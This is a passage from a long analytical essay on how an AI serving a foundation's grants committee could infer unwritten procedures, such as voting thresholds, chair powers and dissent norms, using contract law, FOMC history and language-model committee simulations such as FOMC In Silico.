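A procedure that combines parts of two others doesn't always produce a result between theirs. Suppose every change to the figure needs six votes, and members judge each proposal as it comes. If the chair speaks first and proposes 40, six members accept it. If the member at 30 speaks first and proposes 30, six members accept that too, and the members at 20 and 30 then refuse any increase. The budget ends at 30, which is lower than under either the bylaws or current practice.

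Mixing written rules and unwritten conventions also gives a lot of power to whoever designs the mixture. A designer who sees the budgets first can choose the combination that produces the budget they prefer. The designer therefore needs a ranking of text and practice that was set before anyone knew the result.

### How contract law ranks words and conduct

American contract law has such a ranking. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law on sales of goods and other commercial dealings that the states have adopted with small variations. Section 1-303 ranks four sources of meaning for contracts whose wording conflicts with the surrounding conduct. Each source has a rough equivalent at the foundation.

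| Rank | Source in contract law | Equivalent at the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Express terms, meaning the words of the agreement | The bylaws and the AI's written instructions |
| 2 | Course of performance, or how the parties have carried out this contract | How members have handled relief since they adopted the instructions |
| 3 | Course of dealing, or how the same parties behaved in earlier transactions | How the same members decided before that |
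| 4 | Usage of trade, or what people in that business regularly do | How charitable foundations usually decide |

Under the text that the New York State Senate publishes, a court must first read the words and the conduct as consistent whenever that is reasonable, and it applies the ranking only when it can't. A chair can wait for six votes under a bylaw that lets four pass a budget, so both the practice and the bylaw stand. The chair's monopoly on proposals contradicts a bylaw that lets any member propose, so the bylaw prevails. Combining the six-vote practice with open proposals gives the mixture that ends between 30 and 40.

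Conduct can still matter where it contradicts the text, because a course of performance can show that someone has waived a term. According to the law firm Benesch, a course of performance requires repeated occasions to perform, and the other party must know about the conduct and have a chance to object, but not object. If only the chair made proposals at twenty meetings, and all the members saw this and did not object, they may have waived their right to propose, in which case the prediction returns to 40.

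Section 2-209 of the Code lets a party withdraw a waiver for the future by giving reasonable notice, unless the other side has relied on it so heavily that withdrawal would be unjust. *Robert's Rules* has a similar rule, under which a custom that conflicts with the bylaws lasts until a member objects. The foundation's AI could follow the custom for now and tell all seven members that any of them can end it by objecting.

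The West Virginia Legislature's *Course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade* also requires a party who wants to rely on evidence of trade usage to give the other side enough notice to prevent unfair surprise. An AI that plans to fill a gap with what other foundations do should likewise warn the committee first.

The comparison is weaker on consent, because both parties to a contract have agreed to it, while a committee member may have joined long after a practice began. Silence also proves little when objecting is risky. Colorado's legislators treat an appeal against the presiding officer as a vote of no confidence, so their failure to appeal is little evidence that they have waived anything. An AI should infer a waiver only where a member could have objected without much risk.

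### Instructions as incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare AI instructions in general to contracts. They describe the alignment problem as a difference between the reward function, the goal that designers specify for a system, and what people value. Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem between people, where a principal wants an agent to act on their behalf but can't spell out everything the agent should do.

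As *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) summarises the argument, the ideal would be a complete contingent contract, which specifies the right behaviour in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete, and trying to cover everything makes them complex and strange. People manage with incomplete contracts because laws, customs and shared understandings outside the contract fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can draw on these to fill the gaps in an instruction, as people do.

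For example, the foundation's instructions may not mention what to do if police charge a grantee's treasurer with theft the day before a payment. A human grants officer would hold the payment and call the committee, without thinking of this as an addition to the instructions.

The argument counts against applying the text alone, because on this view the members never meant it to be applied that way. It helps less in choosing among conflicting outside norms. The committee's six-vote convention, the customs of other foundations and the law on charities could each complete the same instruction differently. Section 1-303 at least ranks the parties' own conduct above the habits of their trade. Neither source deals with norms that are clear but unfair, such as a custom that newer members keep quiet.

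### What longer deliberation does to each practice

A practice that makes sense in a two-hour meeting may not make sense in a discussion without a time limit. No real committee has deliberated for as long as it liked, so nobody can observe what happens to these practices when time is not scarce. The conclusions here come from reasoning about what each practice is for, so they are less certain than findings from votes or experiments.

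Unanimous consent exists to save time, so it loses most of its purpose in a long simulated discussion. The member at 20 has no reason to stay silent so that everyone can go home, and the other six have no reason to fear a debate. Senator Tuberville's objection to military promotions would have achieved very little if the Senate had had unlimited time to vote on each one. A simulation that removed the time limit but still let one objection stop a proposal would give the objector a veto that no longer had a basis. The AI should instead treat an objection as a request for debate and an ordinary vote.

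Vote trading requires other issues to trade, and a discussion of the flood budget alone has none. The chair could still promise the member at 30 a favour for supporting 60, but an AI that simulates the promise can't make the chair keep it. The member would get a larger budget than they wanted and nothing in return. So the AI should leave out new trades, but it may need to account for existing ones. If the member at 30 already owes the chair a favour for help last year, that is a real reason to support a higher figure.

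The AI could also simulate several gaps together, which would let members trade across them. If it carried out the whole package, everyone would get what they bargained for. But the position exchange model of EU bargaining suggests that members outside a trade might lose from it, so the committee should decide whether to allow such trades before the AI starts combining gaps.

Members can defer to senior colleagues because those colleagues know more. Suppose a new member treats the chair's judgement of the flood damage as worth four site reports, and has read one report. The chair's judgement then makes up four-fifths of what the member relies on. After a longer discussion brings in 15 more reports, it makes up one-fifth. This kind of deference should fade as evidence accumulates. If it disappeared in the earlier example of a deferential committee, the budget would fall from 70 to 50.

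Other kinds of deference may last. More reports won't stop a member from giving way because the chair controls appointments, or because the member thinks founders deserve the final word on how generous to be. A longer discussion might even give a dominant chair more time to wear people down. Choosing the chair by seniority has a different purpose, to avoid a fight over the post, and discussing a flood budget doesn't affect it.

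Even with unlimited time, a committee has reason to follow precedent, because it lets members treat similar grantees alike and lets grantees plan. Precedent also saves members from arguing the same point twice, but that is unimportant when time is unlimited. Longer deliberation will probably change how members use a precedent more than whether they respect it, since they have time to notice how a new flood differs from the last one. The AI should not count its own earlier predictions as precedents, because one wrong prediction could then support the next.

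The consensus norm has at least two purposes. One is to make sure the majority has heard the minority, which a long discussion can achieve without requiring six votes. The other is to keep members on good terms, because they have to work together next month, and that reason for seeking consensus remains even after a long discussion. The simulation also has to represent the effects of delay. In a real meeting, a member who holds out against everyone else eventually gets tired, and the majority worries about grantees with no roof. If simulated members can wait forever without these pressures, the one at 20 has no reason to compromise.

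### Why a practice needs a date

A practice can change while a committee's instructions stay the same, as the blue slip did under successive chairs. The Federal Open Market Committee's practices have recently changed faster than those of most committees. The table covers some meetings from Jerome Powell's last year as chair and every meeting under his successor, Kevin Warsh, up to October 2026.

| Meeting | Chair | Votes against | What the dissenters wanted |
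|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Powell | 2 | A cut in interest rates |
| October 2025 | Powell | 2 | One a larger cut, one no cut |
| December 2025 | Powell | 3 | One a larger cut, two no cut |
| April 2026 | Powell | 4 | One a cut, three a statement that did not hint at cuts |
| June 2026 | Warsh | 0 | |
| July 2026 | Warsh | 3 | A rise |
| September 2026 | Warsh | 0 | |
| October 2026 | Warsh | 2 | A rise |

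Burns (2026), in *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970*, counts ten meetings before anyone voted against Powell. Morningstar's *Just how divided is the Fed?* describes him as known for his ability to foster consensus. But in July 2025, two Federal Reserve governors dissented together for the first time since 1993, according to Meenan (2025), in *Federal Reserve Split on Appropriate Monetary Policy for 2026*. NDTV Profit's *Fed Minutes Show 'Many' Officials Lean Against December Cut* (2025) reports that October's two dissenters disagreed with the decision in opposite directions. The Los Angeles Times' *December interest rate cut was a close call for some Fed officials* (2025) called the three dissents in December unusual for a committee that typically works by consensus.

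Gioino (2026) reports in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* that the four dissents of April 2026 matched the number in October 1992, when two members wanted an immediate rate cut and two dissented in the opposite direction. A simulation based on the committee's record up to 2024 would have produced far more agreement.

A simulation that extended the rising trend would also have been wrong. Warsh took over in late May, and his first meeting had no dissents. His first four meetings had five votes against out of 48, or about 10%, which isn't far above the 7.5% that Meade found for the Greenspan years.

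The counts also don't show that members' objections changed. In April, three of the four dissenters agreed with the rate decision and objected only to wording that leaned towards future cuts (Federal Reserve, 2026). In July the same three, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, voted against the rate decision itself. The number of members who opposed the rate decision therefore rose from one to three, even though the number of dissents fell from four to three.

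By then the committee had also changed how it reports its votes. Its statements now open with the vote on approving the statement, which the accounting firm EY distinguishes from a vote on the rate. EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* argues that the new form leaves members little room to record disagreement about the reasons for a decision. Anyone comparing dissents across 2026 has to allow for this change.

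The convention may be changing along with the votes. Members in the Greenspan years reportedly regarded more than two dissents as a rebellion. After the three in July, Warsh said he had hoped for a "good family fight" and that "messier" meetings lead to better policy, according to Financial Express' *US Fed keeps rates unchanged, but with 3 dissents* (2026). Members have less reason to fear a rebuke for dissenting if the chair praises dissent. At the September meeting, the committee raised the rate by a quarter point, as The Straits Times' *US Fed hikes rates, sees more tightening in search of ‘timelier’ drop* reports. The July dissenters had wanted a rise of that size, so September's unanimous vote doesn't show that the old limit had returned.

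The minutes show disagreement that the votes leave out, but members did not always suppress that disagreement. Associated Press' *Fed minutes* (2026) reports that in June many officials expected the rate to end the year at or slightly below its current level, and many expected it to end higher. They could hold those views and still agree on that day's rate. WFTV's *Fed minutes* (2026) reports that in October "some" officials wanted a rise but only two voted for one. The others may not have had a vote, since only 12 of the 19 participants vote. Most regional bank presidents take turns voting, so the number of dissents can change in January even if nobody has changed their mind or feels any less bound.

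Over a longer period, the committee's practice on dissent has varied. Thornton and Wheelock (2014), in *Making sense of dissents*, found that dissents were rare for about 20 years after 1936, began to increase in the late 1950s, and rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s. MUFG's *New Era of Fed FOMC Dissent Expected* (2026) treats 1965 to 1995 as a period of frequent dissent and the next thirty years as a period of consensus. Dissent also varied by chair. By Burns's count, William McChesney Martin led 62 meetings before the first dissent, while Paul Volcker faced two dissents at his first meeting and four at his second.

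The foundation's AI therefore has to choose which date's version of each practice to use, and it may need two versions. Suppose the members adopted its instructions under a former chair who wanted all seven votes, and the present chair accepts six. The former practice is the better guide to what members meant by a word such as "emergency", since each of them had a veto when they chose it, but the present practice better indicates what they would decide about a flood today. Section 1-303 similarly favours recent conduct by ranking the parties' behaviour under the contract above their earlier dealings.

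### Whether the simulated committee may change its procedure

Real committees sometimes revise their procedures to improve their discussions. In October 2026, Fed Chair Kevin Warsh announced that the Federal Open Market Committee would hold fewer votes. Mint's *Warsh is changing the Fed. Its inflation problem remains* reports that the committee will vote at seven meetings in 2027 and six in 2028, instead of eight. The remaining meetings are for discussing strategy. The first, on 26 and 27 October 2027, will have neither a vote nor a statement, according to *Fed sẽ không bỏ phiếu về lãi suất tại cuộc họp tháng* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. Warsh described the schedule as "an institutional choice affecting the nature and the quality of our deliberations", as quoted in Mint's *US Fed Chair Kevin Warsh to bring major change to FOMC’s 2027*.

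NDTV Profit's *US Fed To Reduce Rate-Setting Meetings From 2027, Eyes Price Stability* reports that he wants the extra time for "thinking anew about big questions", which is close to the purpose of an extended deliberation. Researchers may eventually be able to check whether members dissent less, or differently, after a meeting at which they only talked. With one or two such meetings a year, researchers will need a long time to separate that effect from other changes.

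A simulated committee that could never change its procedure would be less free than the real one, but one with complete freedom could change the outcome before it discussed the question. The members at 50, 60, 70 and 80 could begin by abolishing both of the foundation's customs, and the budget would rise from 40 to 50 because of a procedural vote that the real committee never held. In real life the other three would probably get notice of that vote and a chance to argue against it, and they could make the majority regret it at later meetings, which a simulation of a single gap doesn't include.

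It seems reasonable to let simulated members do what real members can do on the spot, such as extending a discussion, changing the order of business or waiving a minor rule with everyone's consent. They should not be able to amend the bylaws or drop a convention that protects someone. If the simulated members keep demanding such a change, the AI can report that to the real committee. For example, it might report that five members would probably like to end the chair's monopoly on proposals.

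### When the candidates disagree

These arguments usually leave more than one defensible procedure. The AI can then run all of them, act when they lead to the same decision, and otherwise ask the committee.

A defensible candidate procedure fits the committee's past decisions and complies with the law and the bylaws. For example, the AI can leave out a procedure in which the chair gets 80 with four votes, because the past budget of 43 nearly rules it out. The AI should settle the list of candidate procedures before it runs anything, so that nobody can add or remove one because of the result.

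Many gaps will be easy to resolve. Suppose a grantee needs $500 from the existing fund for a pump to keep its archive dry. If all seven members would approve, every procedure on the list leads to a payment, and the AI can make it without knowing how the committee really decides. Agreement among the procedures shows only that the choice between them doesn't matter here. If the AI has misjudged what the members want, every result will rest on the same mistake.

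The flood budget is harder because the candidates give figures from $30,000 to $50,000. If the AI raised the fund from $20,000 to $30,000 right away and asked only about the rest, it could cost the grantees money, even though the step looks cautious because no candidate gives a lower figure. Under the six-vote convention, the chair can raise the fund from $20,000 to $40,000 but can't raise it at all from $30,000. If some repairs can't wait, the AI could pay for them as an advance on next year's relief fund, so that this year's discussion still starts from $20,000.

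When the AI does ask, it should write to all seven members, because asking only the chair gives the chair another chance to control the agenda. It should ask about the procedure as well as the amount, because learning whether relief increases need six votes will settle many later gaps, and an answer of $40,000 will settle only one.

The committee may not be able to reply in time. If its email decisions must be unanimous, for example, one member can block any answer until the next meeting. The members can adopt a default in advance, such as letting the AI spend up to $1,000 per grantee on urgent repairs until they meet.

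## Building and checking the simulated committee

Before an AI can run a candidate procedure, a designer has to turn each of its practices into something a program can carry out, such as a speaking order, a threshold for dissent or a rule for failed proposals. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, did this for the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). Their simulation has twelve language-model agents, one for each voting member, and they tested it on 218 real meetings. It predicts interest rates accurately, but its accuracy depends very little on the procedure.

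### How the simulated meeting works

Each agent plays one member, using a persona based on the member's biography, recent speeches and apparent leanings. Kevin Warsh's persona, for example, describes him as a firm opponent of inflation but in favour of rate cuts for now. The agents also read the economic data available before the meeting, the committee's last statement, a news summary and a report on regional conditions. Each then privately recommends a rate and gives a confidence score.

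The program converts that score into a margin of uncertainty, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point):

uncertainty = 25 × (1 − confidence) ÷ confidence

An agent that is 50% confident has an uncertainty of 25 basis points, and one that is 80% confident has 6.25. Agents treat a colleague's argument as imperfect evidence about the right rate, and they move further toward the colleague's rate when they are less certain of their own. If the argument also has an uncertainty of 25 basis points, the standard rule for combining two normal distributions moves the agent at 50% halfway to the colleague's rate, but the agent at 80% only about 6% of the way. In the runs for 2026, every member's average confidence was at least 80%, so an argument of that strength would hardly move any of them.

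The meeting has two rounds. The chair opens by describing the committee's main problem, such as high inflation alongside a weakening job market, without naming a rate. In the first round, members discuss the economy, junior members first, again without naming a rate. The chair sums up where they agree and differ. In the second round, members say which rate they favour. The chair then proposes a single rate, and each member signals support, discomfort or an intention to dissent. If enough members are uncomfortable, the chair may revise the proposal before the vote.

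The proposal passes if fewer than half the members dissent. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates. (The paper's description of the rule leaves out a split of six to six.)

### Conventions as settings

Kazinnik and Sinclair had to supply most of this procedure themselves, because the committee's written rules contain so little of it. The Rules of Procedure in the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Rules and Authorizations* (2026) require a quorum of seven, including at least one representative of the regional reserve banks, and have the secretary prepare the agenda in consultation with the chair. They set no speaking order, don't require the chair to propose a rate, and mention a majority only for policy votes between meetings.

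Evidence about the real committee's practice therefore has to come from elsewhere. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a smaller simulation of the same committee, draws on transcripts of its meetings and reports that members choose among alternatives that staff economists have drafted. Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, said in Marketplace's *Why the Fed is so divided right now* (2025) that the outcome of almost every meeting is "pretty much determined before the meeting begins".

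| Practice | In the simulation | At the real committee |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking order | Junior members first | The Rules of Procedure set none |
| When the chair names a rate | After both rounds | Greenspan usually did so early, while Bernanke tended to speak last |
| What members vote on | Any rate the chair proposes | An alternative that staff have drafted |
| Where members settle the outcome | In the meeting | Mostly beforehand, according to Tarullo |
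| How often members dissent | 4 to 8% of votes on a typical committee, by design | It has varied widely by period and chair |
| If the chair's proposal fails | The median becomes the rate | The Rules of Procedure don't provide for it |

Some of these differences are deliberate. Kazinnik and Sinclair have junior members speak first so that senior ones don't sway them. That is a good reason to adopt the practice, but it isn't evidence that this committee follows it.

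Other differences may be hard to avoid. A simulation of the meeting alone will miss most of the bargaining if members do it by phone the week before. One prompt partly allows for this with an instruction for agents to start from any positions they reached in informal consultations. The real practice may also be changing, since Warsh wants members to debate outcomes they haven't settled in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Kevin Warsh Wanted a ‘Good Family Fight’ at the Fed*.

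A designer also has to check that the program follows the stated procedure. In the paper's description, the chair opens without revealing a preferred rate, and members don't name one in the first round. But the published prompts require the chair to end the opening statement with a preferred rate and members to end every response with one. Unless the program removes those figures before passing the text on, every agent would know the chair's preference from the start, and speaking first would do little to protect junior members from its influence.

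Kazinnik and Sinclair also adjusted how far a member must disagree before dissenting, until the simulated rate of dissent matched the historical rate of roughly 4 to 8% of votes. The match therefore can't count as evidence that the simulation is realistic.

Kazinnik and Sinclair also built a mechanical benchmark, which starts from the same private opinions but replaces the discussion and vote with a formula based on Riboni and Ruge-Murcia's 2010 voting model. The benchmark represents each member's reluctance to oppose the chair with a number called the dissent cost, which is 10 for the chair, 3.0 for governors and 2.5 for reserve bank presidents. Members with a higher dissent cost accept proposals further from their own view before voting against them. In the version of the simulation presented in March 2026, a member tolerated a gap of 20 basis points multiplied by the dissent cost, so a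 governor would accept a proposal up to 60 basis points away and a bank president one up to 50 away.

Kazinnik and Sinclair chose these costs to produce the historical rate of dissent, but other combinations could produce it too. For example, raising the cost for governors and lowering it for bank presidents could shift dissents from governors to presidents while leaving the total number unchanged.

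### Why accurate predictions don't identify the procedure

For each of the 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026, the simulation started from the real interest rate, previous statement and list of members. The table compares its predictions with those of the mechanical benchmark and two simpler methods. One always predicts no change, and the other is a Taylor rule, a formula that sets the rate from inflation and the state of the economy.

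| Method | Average error, in basis points | Rises, cuts and holds predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 8.3 | 90.8% |
| Same opinions, mechanical vote | 7.5 | 93.1% |
| Always no change | 12.6 | 66.1% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% |

At the 74 meetings where the committee moved the rate, the full simulation had an average error of 12.8 basis points, compared with 37.0 for a prediction of no change. The simulation correctly identified 39 of the 40 rises and 29 of the 34 cuts, but it usually underestimated very large moves.

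However, the discussion contributed almost nothing to them. The mechanical vote and a version that combined the members' private opinions without discussion (8.0 basis points) both had slightly smaller average errors. Kazinnik and Sinclair also recalculated all 218 decisions under median voting, supermajority rules, a unanimity rule and different levels of power for the chair. The average error stayed between 8.17 and 8.67 basis points, a small range for a committee that normally moves in steps of 25.

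The procedures give nearly the same result because the simulated members usually agree. If all seven members of the foundation wanted a relief budget between 39 and 41, then open amendment, a chair's take-it-or-leave-it offer and a six-vote requirement would all produce a budget of about 40. A thousand such decisions would confirm that the AI understands the members' opinions but provide almost no evidence about how they settle disagreements. That evidence matters for decisions like the flood budget, where members' preferences range from 20 to 80.

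The real procedure may also have already influenced the agents' private opinions. The agents read the real committee's last statement, which its members had bargained over, and their personas draw on speeches by people who knew what their colleagues would accept. If a member asks for a quarter-point rise in a speech because a half-point rise has no chance, a persona based on that speech will ask for a quarter point too. Adding a consensus norm to the simulated meeting could then count the same compromise twice.

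Resetting the simulation to the real rate before each meeting keeps errors from accumulating. In the March version, Kazinnik and Sinclair also ran a chained test, in which each simulated decision became the starting point for the next meeting. Errors rose sharply when the Federal Reserve changed course. Holm-Hadulla (2026) notes that accuracy was much lower in this test in his comments for the European Central Bank, *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*. If the foundation's AI fills many gaps between meetings, and each payment affects what is left for the next, the chained test resembles its situation more closely than the test with resets.

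In a sample of 60 meetings, leaving out the economic round or the chair's opening raised dissent by about 40% but didn't measurably change accuracy. Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that deliberation makes the committee agree without making it better informed.

That may be true of the agents, but nobody has removed the economic round from the real committee to see whether dissent rises by a similar amount. Language models sometimes agree with one another more readily than people do, so the effect could come from the models rather than the convention. A removal test shows what a step does in the simulation, but evidence that it does the same for the real members has to come from their own meetings.

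### Remembering the answer

A language model may also predict past decisions well because its training data included accounts of them. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked the agents' underlying model for each decision without giving it any economic data, its answers matched the actual rate change for 97.2% of meetings.

They give two reasons to think the simulation doesn't rely on this memory. The average error was 8.2 basis points for the 196 meetings before the model's training data ended in October 2023, and 9.1 for the 22 meetings after that. Nine of the ten largest errors came at meetings the model could recall correctly, including the emergency cut of March 2020. A simulation that copied remembered answers should have made small errors at those meetings.

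The evidence is reassuring but not conclusive. Twenty-two meetings is a small sample. For the 23 meetings since late 2023, the simulation identified rises, cuts and holds correctly only 78.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for all earlier meetings. Recent meetings may simply have been harder to predict, because accuracy was almost as low (79.3%) for 2015 to 2019, a period for which the model's memory could have included the answers. Memory can also affect the simulation more subtly, since information about how a member's career turned out may lead the model to play that person as more consistent than they seemed at the time.

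Seok and colleagues instructed their model to forget what it knew about a meeting. When they then asked it about car sales in the Cleveland area, most of its answer contradicted the Federal Reserve's own report, which it had described correctly before. This shows that the instruction changed the answer, but not that the information stopped affecting how the agents voted.

Forecasts recorded before a decision avoid the problem. Kazinnik and Sinclair's first two, made in April 2026, predicted a cut that month and a rise in June, but the committee did neither. A corrected version of the program gets both meetings right, but only in hindsight. For July, the paper gives a forecast of 3.583%, close to the midpoint of 3.625% that the committee kept. Its April forecasts for September and October were both 3.75%. Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision* reports a range of 3.75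 to 4% after the October meeting, so both forecasts were 12.5 basis points below the midpoint. Kazinnik and Sinclair planned to replace them with new forecasts in the week before each meeting.

### When the chair's proposal fails

The simulated chair's proposal passed at 98% of the 218 meetings, so the rule for a failed proposal hardly affected the historical results. The rule matters much more in an experiment on political pressure.

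In this experiment, the US president wants a rate of 2.625% at the July 2026 meeting, one percentage point below the current rate. Without pressure, the simulated committee settles on 3.81%. Kazinnik and Sinclair then move the chair's proposal some or all of the way towards the president's figure. Once it has moved at least a quarter of the way, eight to eleven of the other eleven members dissent, the proposal fails and the median becomes the rate. Even when the chair proposes the president's rate, the result is 3.80%. Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that the committee's rules can block a chair whom the president controls.

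But the rule that blocks the chair is one they wrote. The real Rules of Procedure contain no provision for adopting the median, or anything else, after a failed proposal. With a different fallback rule, the same votes would have a different result:

| If the chair's proposal of 2.625% fails | Resulting rate | Difference from 3.81% |
|---|---|---|
| The median becomes the rate | About 3.80% | About −1 basis point |
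| The current rate stays | 3.625% | −18.5 basis points |
| The chair proposes again until something passes | Depends on who gives way first | Unknown |

If the current rate stays in place when a proposal fails, a chair acting for the president can block a rise that most members want by proposing something they will reject. This moves the rate 18.5 basis points in the president's favor, nearly twice the 9.7-point fall produced by a public campaign in the same experiment, in which every member heard about the president's demand.

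The March version of the simulation used yet another voting rule, which set the final rate at a weighted average of the chair's proposal and the committee's median. If the chair's weight were a quarter, a proposal one percentage point below the median would lower the rate by 25 basis points, however many members objected. That version's average error over 215 meetings was 9.1 basis points, little worse than the July version's 8.3, though it correctly predicted rises, cuts and holds less often (77.2% against 90.8%). Other parts of the program had also changed, so the difference doesn't show which voting rule is better. Two versions with similar errors on past rates can still give different predictions of whether a captured chair can move the rate at all.

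The median is a reasonable guess if members would respond to a failed proposal by proposing other rates until one won. The simulation also leaves out remedies that the committee's written rules give members. Any three of them can call a meeting, and they elect their chair at the first regular meeting each year. The committee's September 1977 straw polls suggest that members actually respond to a doomed proposal by negotiating further. A designer could run the experiment with each of these fallback rules and report the range of results.

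Falling back on the median also requires that one exists. Holm-Hadulla notes that central banks often decide on several things at once, such as the rate and what to say about future rates, and such decisions may have no well-defined median. For example, there may be none when three members choose among cutting the rate now, holding it while hinting at a cut, and holding it without a hint.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
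|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cut | Hold with a hint | Hold without a hint |
| B | Hold with a hint | Hold without a hint | Cut |
| C | Hold without a hint | Cut | Hold with a hint |

A and C prefer cutting to holding with a hint, A and B prefer holding with a hint to holding without one, and B and C prefer holding without a hint to cutting. Whichever option the committee adopts, two of the three members would prefer another. Real members also disagree about wording, as three of the four dissenters did in April 2026. If the simulated members voted only on the rate, those three would appear satisfied.

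### Who dissents, and why

Counting dissents is a better test than measuring the error in the rate, but a simulation can get the count right for the wrong reasons. In April 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated the committee's six remaining meetings of the year. When they used the chair and economic outlook they then expected, the simulated members cast 1.5 dissents per meeting. The real committee averaged 1.8 over the five meetings from April to October.

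The simulated dissenters were mostly doves, members who favour lower rates, and Neel Kashkari was one of the most frequent. The real Kashkari dissented in July because he wanted a rise, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Divided FOMC holds rates steady* (2026). Lisa Cook, also a dove in the simulation, dissented in October in favour of a rise. Inflation had risen more than the simulation assumed, so both may have changed their minds for reasons that any forecast made in spring would have missed. A fairer test would give their agents the data for each meeting and check whether the agents' positions change too.

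The paper's count of dissents is also uncertain. The text of its appendix gives the figures above, but a table there shows about 0.37 dissents per meeting, mostly by members who favour higher rates. The table seems to come from an earlier version of the program.

The Warsh persona changed between versions as well. In the earlier version, Warsh's agent preferred a rate of 3.38% and sided with the doves. In the later one, which uses a richer persona, it preferred 3.64%, about the committee's median. This matters for the finding that replacing Jerome Powell with Warsh made almost no difference to the rate, because a new chair who already agrees with the median member has little reason to seek a different one.

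Errors in personas can have large effects. In another experiment, Kazinnik and Sinclair replaced four of the twelve members with past policymakers, using the same economic data throughout. A committee with four new hawks, members who favour higher rates, ended the year with a rate 168 basis points above that of a committee with four new doves. At the first meeting, the new hawks and new doves wanted rates only 37 basis points apart on average. Most of the final gap built up over four meetings, as each decision became the starting point for the next.

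### The same agents under other rules

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, tests more directly how much rules matter to simulated groups. He set up small markets with four buyers and four sellers, all played by language models. The buyers valued the good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and it cost the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85 to provide. The best possible result is three trades, with total gains of 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. He kept the models, values, costs and instructions the same and changed only the rules of exchange.

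| Rule of exchange | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|
| Call market: everyone submits a sealed price, and a program matches them | 88.6% |
| Continuous auction: traders arrive one at a time and can accept or post offers | 71.5% |
| Sellers post prices and buyers choose | 66.5% |
| Buyers post prices and sellers choose | 66.2% |
| Random pairs bargain, with one proposal from each side | 56.4% |

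The best rule also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved all the possible gains in the call market but only 35.2% in the continuous auction, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81.4%. So a designer who tested a model under one rule could badly misjudge how it would behave under another. Even in this simple market, the rules can matter as much as the choice of model, though Chupilkin used a single set of values and costs and warns against treating the figures as stable.

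In one of his results that is especially relevant to a simulated chair, the side that posted take-it-or-leave-it prices got the smaller share of the gains from trade. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices, but only 14.3% when they posted prices themselves. Competition doesn't explain this, because at competitive prices the two sides would share the gains about equally. The models seem to have made generous offers to secure a trade. A simulated chair might do the same, and propose 50 to the foundation's members when a real chair who wants 80 would propose 80 and win. The designer would then see a moderate budget and might mistake the model's caution for a consensus norm.

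MiniFed shows how a simulation can miss a practice that no rule requires. Seok and colleagues simulated the FOMC's eight meetings of 2018 with five voting agents, an economist and a legal expert. The economist drafted three options, the voters spoke in random order, and each then voted for one. The simulation chose the same rate as the real committee at six of the eight meetings. It raised the rate in January, when the real committee held it, and held it in September, when the real committee raised it.

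In 2018 the committee raised rates at all four meetings followed by a press conference, in March, June, September and December, and at no others. Someone who knew of that habit could have predicted all eight decisions without any economic data.

The real committee members voted unanimously at every meeting, but the agents representing them often split. Seok and colleagues explain that they couldn't reproduce the hours of discussion that lead real members to a unanimous vote, so they let each agent vote for its preferred option. The simulation also kept William Dudley as a voter all year, although he retired in June.

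Seok and colleagues describe *Blind Judgement*, an earlier simulation in which language models played US Supreme Court justices and voted on real cases. They found its results less satisfying than those of current research and blamed the weaker models of the time. But even with a perfect model of each justice, the designer would still have to choose which vote to predict, since the justices under Chief Justice Waite dissented far more often at their private conference than in their published decisions. A program that has the justices vote only once would be simulating the conference, so an accurate program would seem wrong if the designer compared it with the published record.

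### A checklist for the foundation

The foundation's AI could check its own simulation in five steps.

1. Test it on decisions that played no part in building it. If the minutes contain 60 decisions, the AI can write the personas and choose the settings using the first 45, then predict the last 15. It should first count how many of the 15 come out differently under the candidate procedures. If only three do, the test has three useful cases, however accurate the other twelve predictions are. It should also run the 15 as a chain, with each simulated budget as the next status quo.

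2. Compare the discussions as well as the outcomes. The minutes and drafts may show who spoke first, who objected, who changed their figure and after whose remarks. The AI should keep some of these patterns out of the tuning. If it adjusts the simulation until members object as often as they really do, it can still test whether the right members object, and to what.

3. Remove one convention at a time, then try removing pairs. At the foundation, dropping only the six-vote requirement raises the flood budget from 40 to 80, and dropping only the chair's monopoly on proposals leaves it at 40 or lowers it. Dropping both gives 50, which nobody could work out by adding up the two separate effects. A convention whose removal changes none of the past decisions has no support from those outcomes, even if it would determine the flood budget.

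4. Check whether the model already knows the results. The foundation's minutes are probably not in its training data, but the AI's own files may contain a later email that mentions a decision. Each persona should use only documents from before the meeting it is meant to predict. The AI can also ask the model for the decision while withholding the members' views, and rerun the meeting with invented names. If the budget changes with the names, the model is relying on something other than the members' stated positions.

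5. Ask the members to read the transcripts. Each member can mark what they would never have said and what someone would certainly have said but didn't. The AI could also show a member ten pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, from meetings the member didn't attend. Someone who was guessing would pick out the real one at least nine times in only about 1% of such tests, so a member who manages it has noticed something, and the AI should ask what. The answer may be a practice missing from the program, such as the chair phoning the member at 30 before every vote. Members may also object to a transcript because it is accurate and unflattering, so the AI should check their corrections against the minutes before it changes a persona.
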